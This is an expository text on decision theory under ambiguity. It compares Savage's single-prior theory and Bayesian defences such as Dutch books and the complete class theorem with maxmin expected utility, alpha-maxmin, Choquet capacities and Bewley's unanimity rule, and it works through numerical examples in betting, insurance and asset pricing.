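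A person's choices also determine which events are null for her. An event is null if changing the outcomes on it never affects her choices, and her prior then gives it probability zero. Savage therefore needs no outside reference probability, though each person may have different null events.

The sixth axiom is more technical than the others. It requires the person to rank bets on arbitrarily unlikely events, so Savage's own version does not apply to problems with a finite number of states. Abdellaoui and Wakker weaken the axiom and still obtain a unique prior, for example when there are finitely many equally likely states. So the theorem does not depend much on this axiom, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the others, in practice the first or the second.

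### Sure losses

Ramsey and de Finetti made an older argument about bets. Suppose someone will pay up to p dollars for a bet that pays $1 if an event happens, where p is her degree of belief in the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person with a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a bet on each, or $1.02 in total for a certain $1. If both numbers were 0.49 and she were willing to sell at the same prices, she would sell the two bets for 98 cents and owe $1.

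A violation of the addition rule has the same effect. Suppose her numbers are 1/3 for red, 1/3 for black and 0.6 for "red or black". A bookmaker sells her the first two bets for 66.7 cents in total and buys the third from her for 60 cents. The payoffs cancel whichever colour comes up, so she loses 6.7 cents. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person whose numbers obey the laws of probability is safe from it, because each bet she accepts has an expected value of zero or more under those numbers, and so does any collection of them.

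The argument works only if she has one price for each bet at which she will take either side, and Ellsberg's bettor need not have one. She could refuse to pay anything for a bet on black, since it might have no chance of winning, and refuse to sell one for less than 67 cents, since it might win two times in three. Every trade she accepts then has an expected value of at least zero under every prior in her set. The total does too, so no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses.

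A bettor with many priors can pass up a sure gain. Suppose an urn holds only green and yellow balls in unknown proportion, and she is offered a bet on each colour that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if she wins. If she judges the offers one at a time, she turns both down, though together they would pay a certain $1 for 80 cents. Under any single prior, at least one colour has a probability of one half or more, so a Bayesian would buy at least one bet. But the bettor with many priors would also buy if she considered the two offers together. Her mistake is judging them separately, and the sure-loss argument does not apply to someone who considers them together.

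### Averaging over models

A Bayesian who doubts her model puts a prior on the possible models and averages over them. In the call-price example, a trader who thinks volatilities of 10 and 30 per cent equally likely values the call at the average of 3.99 and 11.92, or about 7.96. That is nearly the price at 20 per cent, because the price of a call whose strike equals the share price is almost proportional to volatility. For a call with a strike of 120, averaging the two prices gives 2.79, whereas the Black–Scholes price at 20 per cent is 2.15.

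If the trader sells the call at 7.96 and hedges correctly, she gains nearly 4 when volatility turns out to be 10 per cent and loses nearly 4 when it turns out to be 30 per cent, so she has in effect made an even bet on volatility. Any positive weights on the two models give an arbitrage-free price, so the choice of equal weights comes from her beliefs alone.

An investor with a single prior updates the weights on her models as evidence arrives. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each model's weight by the probability of what actually happened under that model, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose she starts with equal weights on a disaster probability of 1 per cent a year and one of 2 per cent. After a century without a disaster, the weights are 73 and 27 per cent. Her average disaster probability is then 1.27 per cent, which adds 3.4 percentage points to the equity premium in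 the simple model where probabilities of 1 and 2 per cent add 2.7 and 5.4 points.

If she had known for certain that the probability was 1.27 per cent, she would have arrived at the same premium. Critics find this hard to accept. Svetlova and van Elst quote a comparison, which goes back to the economist David Schmeidler, between a coin that many tests have shown to be fair and one that nobody has tested. A Bayesian may give heads a probability of one half for both coins and will then pay the same for a bet on either, though the two numbers feel different. But her priors for the two coins differ. If she thinks every degree of bias in the untested coin equally likely, ten heads in a row raise her probability of another head to 11/12, while for the tested coin it stays close to one half. She would also pay for a trial toss of the untested coin before betting on it. Her prior therefore reflects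 the quality of her evidence and affects how she learns, but it does not make her avoid the untested coin on a single toss. The disagreement is about whether it should.

Averaging over models does not remove fragility, because someone has to choose the prior on the models. Weitzman's investors arrive at an infinite expectation by averaging over possible variances in this way.

### Checking the decision against other priors

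Careful Bayesians recompute a decision under several priors, a practice called sensitivity analysis. For example, a manufacturer might calculate that he should enlarge his factory if the probability of strong demand is above 0.4. If every prior he takes seriously puts that probability between 0.5 and 0.7, he should enlarge the factory, and he doesn't need to settle on an exact number.

Suppose instead that the range runs from 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.3, enlarging has an expected value of 90, 10 less than leaving the works alone. At 0.6, its expected value is 120, 20 more than leaving them alone. He now knows what an error in either direction would cost him, and he can work out what better information is worth. If the probability of high demand is one half, a perfect forecast would let him earn 160 or 100 with equal chances, an average of 130. Enlarging without the forecast gives an average of 110,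 so he should pay up to 20 for it.

When the best choice changes across the range of priors and no more information is available, sensitivity analysis does not settle the decision. A strict Bayesian then thinks harder about her prior and acts on it. If she lets the width of the range influence her choice, for example by leaving the works alone because she is unsure, she has abandoned Savage's theory for one of its rivals.

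### The complete class theorem

Another defence of the single prior starts from the rivals' own choices. Suppose a bettor can win a prize by naming the colour of a ball from an urn with black and white balls in unknown proportion. Or she can bet on white from a second urn, which she knows to hold 49 white balls out of 100. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, use this variant of Ellsberg's problem. The chances of winning are:

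| Choice | Unknown urn all black | Unknown urn all white |
|---|---|---|
| Black, unknown urn | 1 | 0 |
| White, unknown urn | 0 | 1 |
| White, known urn | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Flip a fair coin between the first two | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For any other composition of the unknown urn, the chance lies between the two figures in the row. No single prior supports a bet on the known urn, because either black or white in the unknown urn must have a probability of at least one half. As the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961, the coin flip in the last row gives a better chance than that bet, whatever the unknown urn contains.

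If the known urn held 51 white balls, the coin flip would no longer beat it. Any prior that gives black a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 would then make the known urn the best choice.

This correspondence is general. With two states, each option is a point on a graph, with its expected utility in one state on the horizontal axis and in the other on the vertical axis. By randomising, a person can reach any point on the lines between the options or in the area they enclose. If no reachable point is better in both states than the one she chose, her point lies on the upper right edge of that area, and a straight line passes through it with no reachable point above the line. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and those weights are a prior under which her choice is best. With more states, a plane replaces the line.

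Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions, for any statistical procedure, there is one that is best under some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth is. Statisticians who don't use priors can therefore still limit themselves to procedures that a Bayesian could have chosen.

Kuzmics (2017), *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applies the theorem to ambiguity. Someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate Savage's axioms, but she always chooses as if she were maximising expected utility under one prior. This is true even if she uses Wald's minmax rule, which guards against the worst state. The working-paper version, Kuzmics (2012), *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty*, concludes that if subjects can pick their options by throwing dice,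 no experiment can show that they violate Savage's axioms, as long as they treat known probabilities by expected utility.

The argument requires the bettor to commit herself to the result of the dice or coin. Otherwise, if the coin lands on heads and leaves her with a bet on black from the unknown urn, which she wanted to avoid, she might flip again or go back to the known urn. The argument also treats the urn's uncertainty as resolved before the coin lands, as *Randomize at your own Risk* makes explicit. A person who pictures the coin landing first sees only two ambiguous bets.

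Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested this argument in an experiment. Each subject chose once between a 49 per cent bet on a known urn and a bet on either colour from an unknown one. Some could also have the experimenters flip a coin to pick the colour. Before choosing, some subjects watched two short videos, one explaining that the coin wins half the time whatever the ball and the other that neither side of the coin has a known chance of winning. Among those who watched both, the coin flip option reduced the share betting on the known urn from 58 to 23 per cent, a difference too large to attribute to chance with about 60 people in each group. Most subjects seem to have accepted that they should not take a bet that another available option beats in every case, but not that they should therefore act on one prior when no such option was available.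 Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion has wider appeal than Savage's theory as a standard of good choice, although Kuzmics's own theorem is one of the best arguments for Savage's theory.

### Limit orders

In financial markets, people may not need a coin to randomize their choices. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1, and a risk-neutral investor who may buy or sell up to one unit. Her priors give the good outcome a probability from 1/4 to 3/4, so the asset's expected value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. She follows maxmin expected utility, which ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set of priors. At a price of 0.2, buying could mean an expected loss of 0.7 and selling an expected loss of 0.3, so she does not trade. She stays out at any price between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas a risk-neutral Bayesian would stay out only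 if the price equaled the asset's expected value under her single prior. In 1992 James Dow and Sérgio Werlang used this reasoning to explain why many people do not trade shares at all.

Now let her place a limit order, an instruction that fixes how much to trade at each price before the price is known. Suppose all prices between −1 and 1 are equally likely and carry no information about the asset's value. An order that copies her earlier behaviour would buy below −0.5, sell above 0.5 and do nothing in between. Compare it with an order that buys at every price below 0 and sells at every price above 0. The second order makes an extra purchase a quarter of the time, at an average price of −0.25, and an extra sale a quarter of the time, at an average of 0.25. If the asset turns out to be worth x, the extra profit is

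¼ × (x + 0.25) + ¼ × (0.25 − x) = 0.125.

The unknown value x cancels, so the investor gains 0.125 on average whether the asset ends up good or bad. The second order is better under every prior in her set, and a Bayesian with a probability of one half would place it too. Averaging over the possible prices removes her exposure to the ambiguity, as the coin flip does in Raiffa's argument.

Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that this holds much more widely. Whatever limit order an ambiguity-averse investor chooses, some single prior makes the same order optimal for an expected-utility investor with the same attitude to risk. If she starts from a closed and convex set of priors, the prior can come from her own set. They assume that:

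- she places the order once, before she sees the price, and keeps to it;
- she evaluates known probabilities by expected utility and never chooses an order that another single order beats under every model;
- there are limits on how much she can trade, and her expected utilities are finite;
- either no single price has positive probability or she is not risk-loving;
- every model gives prices and values a joint density relative to one common reference distribution, and the densities vary continuously from model to model.

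The last assumption makes her set of priors dominated. In an example that drops it and lets prices relate to values in any way, a maxmin investor can again prefer to stay out at every price from −1 to 1. But a risk-neutral Bayesian can too, if she believes that the price always equals the asset's expected value.

The theorem weakens explanations of market puzzles that rest on ambiguity aversion, since real investors can place limit orders. Its first assumption is the most open to challenge. An investor can usually cancel an order when the price comes near, and in most theories of ambiguity aversion she would want to. Greinecker and Kuzmics accept this and treat the limit order as a commitment device, without which the behaviour the theorem rules out returns.

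### Consistency and evidence

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler (2009) object to arguments from consistency in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* Gilboa and Schmeidler were not neutral, since they had introduced maxmin expected utility in 1989. The paper compares the axioms to the principle of treating equals equally, which a person can satisfy by treating everyone badly. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless will never change her mind, whatever the medical evidence, yet she violates none of Savage's axioms.

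Gilboa and colleagues also object that the axioms force people to make up numbers. Suppose you see a poster for a talk on "Cydophines and Abordites" and do not know whether these are enzymes, points of grammar or something in algebra. The axioms still require you to assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. One half is hard to defend as neutral, because the same reasoning would give one half to similar claims about semi-cydophines or super-abordites, and because the two classes could also be disjoint or overlap. They see nothing inconsistent in picking a number, but think it irrational to pick one arbitrarily and then insist on it. They have the same worry about a government deciding whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. If a probability of 90 per cent would lead to war and one of 20 per cent to peace, and experts disagree, few people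 would think it rational to choose 90 and proceed as though the figure were known.

Defenders of a single prior also question where the states come from. To show that preferring a known urn to an unknown one violates the second axiom, we have to invent states that describe a draw from both urns, although the bettor will draw from only one. This turns the four bets on offer into 16 imaginable ones, and she never learns which state was true. Similarly, when a president decides whether to go to war, nobody will see the outcome of the course he rejected. By this standard, the axioms are most convincing in small problems with natural states. The 90-ball urn is such a problem, with three states and eight possible bets, so this argument does little to answer Ellsberg's original example.

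Gilboa and colleagues do not claim that violating the axioms is fully rational either. They think a person may have to trade consistency against evidence, and will then give up either the first axiom or the second. Experiments in *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) suggest that people give up the first. Many choices that did not fit expected utility did not fit flexible models of complete preferences either, a sign that people were sometimes unable to rank the options.

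The smoking example is less damaging than it looks, because Bayesians can require priors to respect evidence, and most do. The nuclear example is harder to answer. A Bayesian can say that the government had to do something, and that a government with a low probability would have kept the peace. The complete class theorem supports this reply up to a point, since any sensible policy is best under some prior, but it doesn't show that the prior was useful to the government.

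### Priors found after the choice

The single prior that makes a maxmin choice optimal can change with the prizes. Suppose a bettor guesses the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of black and white. She follows maxmin over all possible compositions, her utility equals money, and she can commit to a randomised choice. If a correct bet on either colour pays $1, she flips a fair coin and expects 50 cents whatever is in the urn. The prior that makes this choice optimal gives black a probability of 1/2. If a correct bet on black pays $3 instead, while white still pays $1, she bets on black with probability 1/4 and expects 75 cents for every composition. The prior that makes this choice optimal gives black a probability of 1/4. The prior has changed although she has learned nothing about the urn, and nobody could work it out until she had solved the maxmin problem.

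Kuzmics's result also covers collections of decisions, and it shows that her two separate choices are a mistake if both offers concern the same ball. Together they bring in $1.25 on average. Betting on white in the first problem and flipping a fair coin in the second would bring in $1.50 on average, whatever the mix of balls in the urn. A maxmin bettor who saw both offers at once would choose this, and a single prior with 1/4 on black supports both parts of the choice. The Bayesian criticism is right in this respect, since treating each decision in isolation costs her an average of 25 cents whatever the mix.

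But the prior still depends on the list of offers. Adding a third offer, which pays $3 on white and $1 on black, moves the prior that supports her best plan back to 1/2. A Bayesian who has formed a prior from what she knows about the urn can answer each offer without knowing the later ones. The complete class theorem does not give the maxmin bettor this advantage, because she cannot tell which prior supports her best plan until she knows every offer.

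## Acting on a set of priors: the worst case and unanimity

Someone who cannot justify choosing one prior over similar ones can use every prior she finds credible. Each option then has a range of expected utilities, so she needs a rule for comparing options. Economists have mostly used maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility, and the unanimity rule, which ranks two options only when their order is the same under every prior.

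### Maxmin expected utility

Judging by the worst case is an old idea. Wald recommended it to statisticians who had no prior to start from, and Cedric Smith proposed intervals of priors in 1961. Neither had axioms showing which patterns of choice the rule amounts to, as Savage had for a single prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supplied them, and the paper appeared in a journal in 1989. In their model a person has a utility function U and a set C of priors, and the value of an option f is

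V(f) = minimum over all priors p in C of [sum over all states s of p(s) × U(f(s))].

She chooses the option with the highest value. If C contains only one prior, this is Savage's formula. The manufacturer's priors put the probability of strong demand between 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest expected value of enlarging the works is 90, so he does not enlarge them and earns a certain 100.

In Ellsberg's urn, let x be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and let the utility of $100 be 1.

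| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value | Prior that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 1/3 | 1/3 | any |
| II (black) | x | 0 | x = 0 |
| III (red or yellow) | 1 − x | 1/3 | x = 2/3 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 2/3 | 2/3 | any |

The bettor prefers I to II and IV to III. No single prior is consistent with both preferences. She has them because she judges bet II as though the urn held no black balls and bet III as though it held no yellow ones.

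She would make the same choices with a narrower range. If she is sure that the urn holds between 24 and 36 black balls, bet II is worth 24/90, or 0.27, and bet III is worth 54/90, or 0.6. Each is still worth less than its alternative with known chances. The same is true for any range that extends both below and above 30 black balls.

### Hedging and the weaker independence axiom

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern mixtures of options. In their setting, taken from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, the outcome in each state may be a lottery with known probabilities. A half-and-half mixture of f and g gives, in every state, a fair coin toss between the outcomes of f and g. Its utility in each state is the average of the utilities of f and g in that state.

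Expected utility theory in this setting rests on an independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. The axiom requires that a person who prefers f to g also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple case in which a sensible person might object. There are two states, and she knows nothing about their probabilities. Option f pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and option g pays the reverse, so by symmetry she is indifferent between them. Mixing f half and half with itself changes nothing, but mixing g half and half with f gives one half in both states, which removes the uncertainty. She may well prefer the second mixture, although the axiom requires her to stay indifferent.

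Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replaced the axiom with two weaker ones.

- Certainty-independence: the independence axiom holds when h is constant, meaning that its outcome does not depend on the state. A constant option cannot hedge anything, so mixing with it gives no reason to change one's mind.
- Uncertainty aversion: if she is indifferent between f and g, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

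The remaining assumptions are conventional. Her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. She does not rank f below g if f's outcome is at least as good in every state, and she is not indifferent among all options.

Like Raiffa's coin flip over the unknown urn, the mixture appeals only to someone who imagines that the coin lands after the state is determined.

### From the axioms to a set of priors

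Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices satisfy these axioms if and only if they follow the maxmin formula for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. A sketch of the proof has five steps.

1. Consider only constant options. For these, certainty-independence is the full independence axiom, so the standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives a utility function.
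2. For any other option, find a constant one that she likes exactly as much, and call its utility the value of the option. This value depends only on the list of utilities that the option yields across the states. Write W(a) for the value of a list a.
3. By certainty-independence, doubling every utility in a list doubles its value, and adding an amount c to every utility adds c to its value. Uncertainty aversion then gives W(a + b) ≥ W(a) + W(b).
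4. Take a list b and look at all lists with a higher value. Because she likes hedging, these form a convex set, and a flat surface through b has the whole set on one side. The slopes of that surface, scaled to add up to one, form a prior. Under this prior b has an expected utility of exactly W(b), and no list has an expected utility below its value.
5. Collect the priors from step 4 for every b, and add their mixtures and limits. Every prior in the collection gives each option at least its value, and one of them gives exactly that, so the value is the minimum over the collection.

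Suppose the probability of an event runs from 0.4 to 0.6. In the worst case, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens is worth 0.4, and so is a bet that pays 1 if it does not. Holding both bets pays 1 for certain, so the pair is worth 1, which is more than the sum of their separate values, 0.8. Under a single prior, the two values would add up to 1.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

If the bettor allows every mix of black and yellow, she values bet II at zero, so she would rather have one sure cent than a chance at $100 on black. Many critics find this unreasonable. Another complaint is that the set has a sharp edge. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, calls it extreme to treat all priors inside the set alike and exclude all others.

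One remedy is to give the best case some weight too. Under the rule called alpha-maxmin, the value of an option is

α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility),

where α lies between 0 and 1. Maxmin is the case α = 1. With every mix allowed, bet II is worth (1 − α) × 2/3 and bet III is worth 1 − α × 2/3. The bettor prefers I to II when α is above one half, and she prefers IV to III under exactly the same condition. At one half she is indifferent in both pairs, like a Bayesian who gives each colour a third. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, fitted this rule to the portfolio choices of 154 people facing two states with unknown probabilities. The best-fitting α was usually just above one half, so worst-case reasoning over the full range would be far too cautious a description of most of them.

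Planners face the same trade-off. Suppose an earthquake threatens three buildings in a city. The city can fully protect two and lose the third, or give each a two-thirds chance of surviving. Exactly one building collapses under the unequal plan, but under the equal plan anywhere from none to three could collapse, with unknown probabilities, because nobody knows how closely the collapses are linked. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies alpha-maxmin to such problems and finds that a preference for equal protection goes with a liking for ambiguity or risk.

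Alpha-maxmin also shows how hard it is to interpret the set C, because the same choices may come from wide ignorance and mild caution or from narrower ignorance and strict caution. Suppose a bettor allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60 and sets α at 0.6. She values bet II at 0.4 × 2/3, or 24/90, and bet III at 1 − 0.6 × 2/3, or 54/90. A strict maxmin bettor who is sure that the urn holds between 24 and 36 black balls assigns the same values. The two bettors also agree on every other bet on the colour of the ball, because the expected utility of any such bet is linear in the number of black balls.

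The theorem gives a unique set only once we have decided to describe a person by the maxmin formula. Gilboa and colleagues note that the set comes from her choices and need not match the probabilities she has been given or has in mind. This weakens the objection that the maxmin rule is too pessimistic, since a moderate person acts on a small set. It also weakens the theory, because if the set reflects both evidence and caution, someone who knows only the evidence cannot predict what a maxmin agent will do without a separate account of how the set is formed.

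### Non-additive probabilities

Schmeidler had already developed a theory in which the bettor has a single measure of belief that need not be additive. He replaced the prior with a capacity, a function v that assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and at least as much to any event as to a smaller event inside it. The beliefs in an event and in its opposite may sum to less than 1. In Ellsberg's urn, v could be 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

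To average payoffs under such beliefs, Schmeidler used a method due to the mathematician Gustave Choquet. The average is the worst payoff, which is certain, plus each further step up in payoff multiplied by the belief that one will get at least that much. *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) repeats an example by Sujoy Mukerji and Jean-Marc Tallon in which an asset pays 1 in a low state and 3 in a high state, and the belief v is 0.3 for the low state and 0.4 for the high one. Owning the asset is worth 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. Selling it short means paying out 3 at worst and 2 less in the low state, which is worth −3 + 2 × 0.3 = −2.4.

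A maxmin investor whose priors give the high state a probability from 0.4 to 0.7 would get the same numbers. Such a match exists whenever the capacity v is convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. Choquet's average is then the lowest expected value over all priors that give each event A a probability of at least v(A).

The theories can still differ, because a capacity records only one number per event. Suppose an investor has two priors over three states, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), together with their mixtures. A claim that pays 0, 3 and 1 in the three states has an expected value of 1.4 under all these priors. If v is the lowest probability of each event, the belief in getting at least 1 is 0.6 and the belief in getting 3 is 0.3, so Choquet's average is 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2. The capacity doesn't record that the first two states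 become more likely together, and it allows priors, such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), that the investor had ruled out.

### The no-trade range

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, used Schmeidler's theory to derive the range of prices at which an ambiguity-averse investor does not trade. Let a claim pay 1 if some event happens, and let the priors give the event a probability p between 0.4 and 0.6. The interest rate is zero, utility equals money, and the investor's wealth is certain to begin with. If she buys a claim at price q, her expected gain is p − q, which is lowest at p = 0.4:

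lowest expected gain from buying = 0.4 − q.

If she sells a claim, she receives q and must pay 1 if the event happens. Her expected gain is q − p, which is lowest at p = 0.6:

lowest expected gain from selling = q − 0.6.

The maxmin investor buys at prices below 0.4 and sells at prices above 0.6, because she judges a purchase by the lowest probability in her set of priors and a sale by the highest. Between those prices she does not trade, since her lowest expected gain from either trade is negative. Greater uncertainty widens this range at both ends.

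For a small enough trade away from certain wealth, only the expected gain matters, so risk aversion does not change the limits of the no-trade price range. It only reduces how much the investor trades when the price is outside that range. Chateauneuf and Ventura showed that, in Schmeidler's theory, an investor has such a range for every asset exactly when utility is concave and the belief in an event plus the belief in its opposite never exceeds 1. This condition on beliefs is weaker than the one Dow and Werlang used. Chateauneuf and Ventura's result also covers negative prices, and so insurance. An insurer with such beliefs takes on a possible loss only for a premium above the highest expected value of that loss.

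Greinecker and Kuzmics's result on limit orders shows that commitment can remove the no-trade range, and an uncertain starting position can remove it too. Suppose the investor already owns one claim and the price is 0.5. Keeping the claim is worth 0.4 to her and selling it brings in 0.5, so she sells. Selling only half would be worth 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, so each further bit she sells helps until she has sold it all. She stops there because her wealth is now certain and she has no wish to sell short. The maxmin investor therefore trades away from her initial holdings to reach certainty.

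### Bewley's unanimity rule

Truman Bewley wanted a theory in which people hold on to what they have. His paper circulated in 1986 and appeared as Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep complete preferences and weaken independence, whereas Bewley keeps independence and drops the requirement that a person can compare any two options. He proved that she then prefers f to g exactly when

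expected utility of f under p > expected utility of g under p, for every prior p in a set C.

The set of priors comes from the trades she finds acceptable, meaning the gains and losses across states that she would prefer to nothing. Any mixture of two acceptable trades is acceptable, and so is any positive multiple of either. The acceptable trades therefore form a convex cone, and any open convex cone that contains all sure gains consists of the trades with a positive expected value under every prior in some set.

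Bewley also assumed that a person strictly prefers to have more in one state and no less in the others. Each prior in the person's set must then give every state a positive probability, so all the priors are equivalent. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker assumption lets the set include the prior with no black balls, so their bettor can value a bet that pays $100 on black at zero.

Under unanimity, Ellsberg's bettor cannot rank I against II, or III against IV, because black may be more or less likely than red. Bewley concedes that Ellsberg's experiments neither support nor contradict his theory. To get predictions, he also assumes inertia, meaning that a person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior.

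Starting from certain wealth, Bewley's rule, unanimity with inertia, gives the same no-trade range as maxmin, because a trade's lowest expected gain is positive exactly when its expected gain is positive under every prior. The rules differ when wealth is uncertain. Suppose a householder may lose 100 in a fire, with a probability between 1 and 3 per cent, and let utility equal money. Her expected loss is at most 3, so under maxmin she will pay up to 3 for full cover. Under Bewley's rule she buys cover only if it costs less than 1, since otherwise the price is at least her expected loss under some prior. An insurer with the same priors and certain wealth wants at least 3 under either rule. If the householder is slightly risk averse, she buys insurance under maxmin but not under Bewley's rule. Bewley thought this might explain why many kinds of insurance do not exist.

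Inertia also prevents the exploitation that incomplete preferences are commonly said to invite. Suppose a person owns the claim, puts the probability that it pays between 0.4 and 0.6, and picks at random whenever she cannot rank two options. She might sell the claim for 45 cents and later buy it back for 55, losing 10 cents even though neither trade was worse under every prior. With inertia she refuses both trades. She accepts only trades that leave her better off under every prior, so no sequence of them can return her to her starting position with less money.

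Bewley acknowledges that his theory explains less than maxmin does. An observer can use it to work out which options a person could choose, but not which one she will choose. Two people with the same priors can reasonably make different decisions, and neither has to be willing to bet against the other. Bewley counts this in the theory's favour, because people often disagree about decisions and seldom bet on them. A Bayesian needs another explanation for why people seldom bet, such as each side suspecting that the other knows more.

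### What counts as the status quo

Inertia makes decisions depend on the starting point. Suppose two householders own identical houses, both have priors from 1 to 3 per cent for the probability of loss, and the premium is 2 per cent of the insured value. The uninsured one stays uninsured and the insured one keeps her policy, because neither buying nor dropping cover is better under every prior. A critic may object that history should not matter to a rational person, and that anyone who can redescribe the status quo can steer the decision.

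Bewley defends inertia as an extra assumption that rational people may satisfy. He writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality", and he gives three versions of the assumption.

- When an opportunity comes as a complete surprise, the status quo is the plan that the person was already following. She changes it only if the new plan is better under every prior.
- When she foresees the opportunity, she plans to use it only if doing so beats not using it, under every prior, at the moment it arrives. Bewley proves that she can always find a plan of this kind that no other plan beats under every prior, provided that the new opportunities are independent of the rest of her life.
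- When life is too complicated to plan in full, she makes rough plans and abandons them only for a clear improvement.

The independence condition is strong. Fire insurance fails it, because the policy pays exactly when the householder has lost her house. The loose third version is closest to ordinary life but has the weakest defence. In one of Bewley's own examples, a person borrows against an uncertain future income and ignores a small chance that someone will offer her insurance against a bad year. If the offer comes, buying the insurance is not better under every prior, so she doesn't buy it. Had she considered the offer earlier, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance if it came, which would have been better under every prior. Her inertia was therefore a mistake, however small the chance of the offer.

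The theory is hard to test for a related reason. An experimenter would need to control what subjects regard as their status quo, and Bewley doubted that anyone could truly surprise subjects in a laboratory, where they expect to receive offers. He suggested comparing what people facing a real danger, such as losing their jobs, will pay for insurance with what people not facing it will accept to provide it.

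### Prices under the two rules

In *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, Rigotti and Shannon (2005) studied a general equilibrium model of agents with Bewley's preferences. They found that uncertainty makes prices indeterminate, meaning that many equilibrium prices are possible, whatever the agents own at the start.

In a small example, everyone consumes 100 in a good year and 50 in a recession, has logarithmic utility, and gives the recession a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. People can trade two claims, one paying 1 in a recession and the other paying 1 in a good year, and the two prices sum to 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth twice as much in a recession as in a good year. If the probability of recession were known to be p, the price ratio of the recession claim to the good-year claim would therefore be 2p/(1 − p), and nobody would trade, since all are alike. With the whole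 set of priors, people trade only if the trade is better under every prior, so nobody trades as long as the price ratio equals 2p/(1 − p) for some p in the set. The ratio can therefore be anything from 4/3 to 3, which means the recession claim can cost anything from 0.57 to 0.75, and the market clears at each of these prices.

If the agents are maxmin instead, the worst prior is the one with p = 0.6, because consumption is lower in the recession. A small trade does not change which prior is worst, so every agent evaluates it like a Bayesian with that prior. The price ratio must therefore be 3, and the recession claim costs 0.75.

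Mandler (2013) sets out the general form of this argument. An agent whose consumption varies by state has only one worst prior in the neighbourhood of her choice. If total resources vary by state, at least one agent's consumption must vary too, and that normally determines prices. Under maxmin, prices are indeterminate only in special cases, such as when total consumption is the same in every state. With consumption of 100 in both states, each agent's indifference curve has a kink at her current position, and the recession claim could cost anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Mandler argues that people's investment decisions can lead an economy into that case.

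Indeterminate prices are a drawback in a theory of prices, though a moderate one when the set of priors is small. With priors from 0.49 to 0.51, the price of the recession claim in the example with uneven consumption must lie between 0.66 and 0.68. Rigotti and Shannon show that, in general, adding a little uncertainty to a standard model changes its equilibria only a little.

### Objective and subjective rationality

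Gilboa and colleagues show that the two rules are compatible by describing one person with two rankings. A preference is objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. The objective ranking may be incomplete because the evidence may not settle every comparison, but the subjective ranking must be complete because she eventually has to decide.

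They impose full independence on the objective ranking, on the ground that a proof that f is at least as good as g extends to mixtures of each with h. From this and some basic conditions they obtain a unanimity rule, with weak inequalities in place of Bewley's strict ones. The subjective ranking needs to satisfy only certainty-independence, because a person may defend a liking for hedges without embarrassment. Two further axioms link the rankings:

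- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is subjectively so too.
- Caution: if f is constant and g is not objectively at least as good as f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Consistency and Caution together give the maxmin rule, with the same utility function and set of priors as the unanimity rule. Suppose the claim has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and utility equals money. The claim's expected value is above 0.39 under every prior, so by Consistency she ranks it at least as high as a sure 0.39. Its expected value is below 0.41 under at least one prior, so by Caution she ranks a sure 0.41 at least as high as the claim. The same reasoning applies to every amount below or above 0.4, so the claim must be worth 0.4 to her, its lowest expected value. She can value any option this way and then compare the values. Uncertainty aversion need not be a separate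 axiom, because it follows from Caution.

Caution and inertia can thus lead to different choices when the priors disagree. Suppose the manufacturer whose priors run from 0.3 to 0.6 has already decided to enlarge his works and can still cancel at no cost. Cancelling gives a sure 100 and enlarging gives an expected value between 90 and 120, so the priors disagree about which is better. Under inertia he goes ahead with the enlargement, and under Caution he cancels it. If he had not yet decided anything, both would have led him to leave the works as they are.

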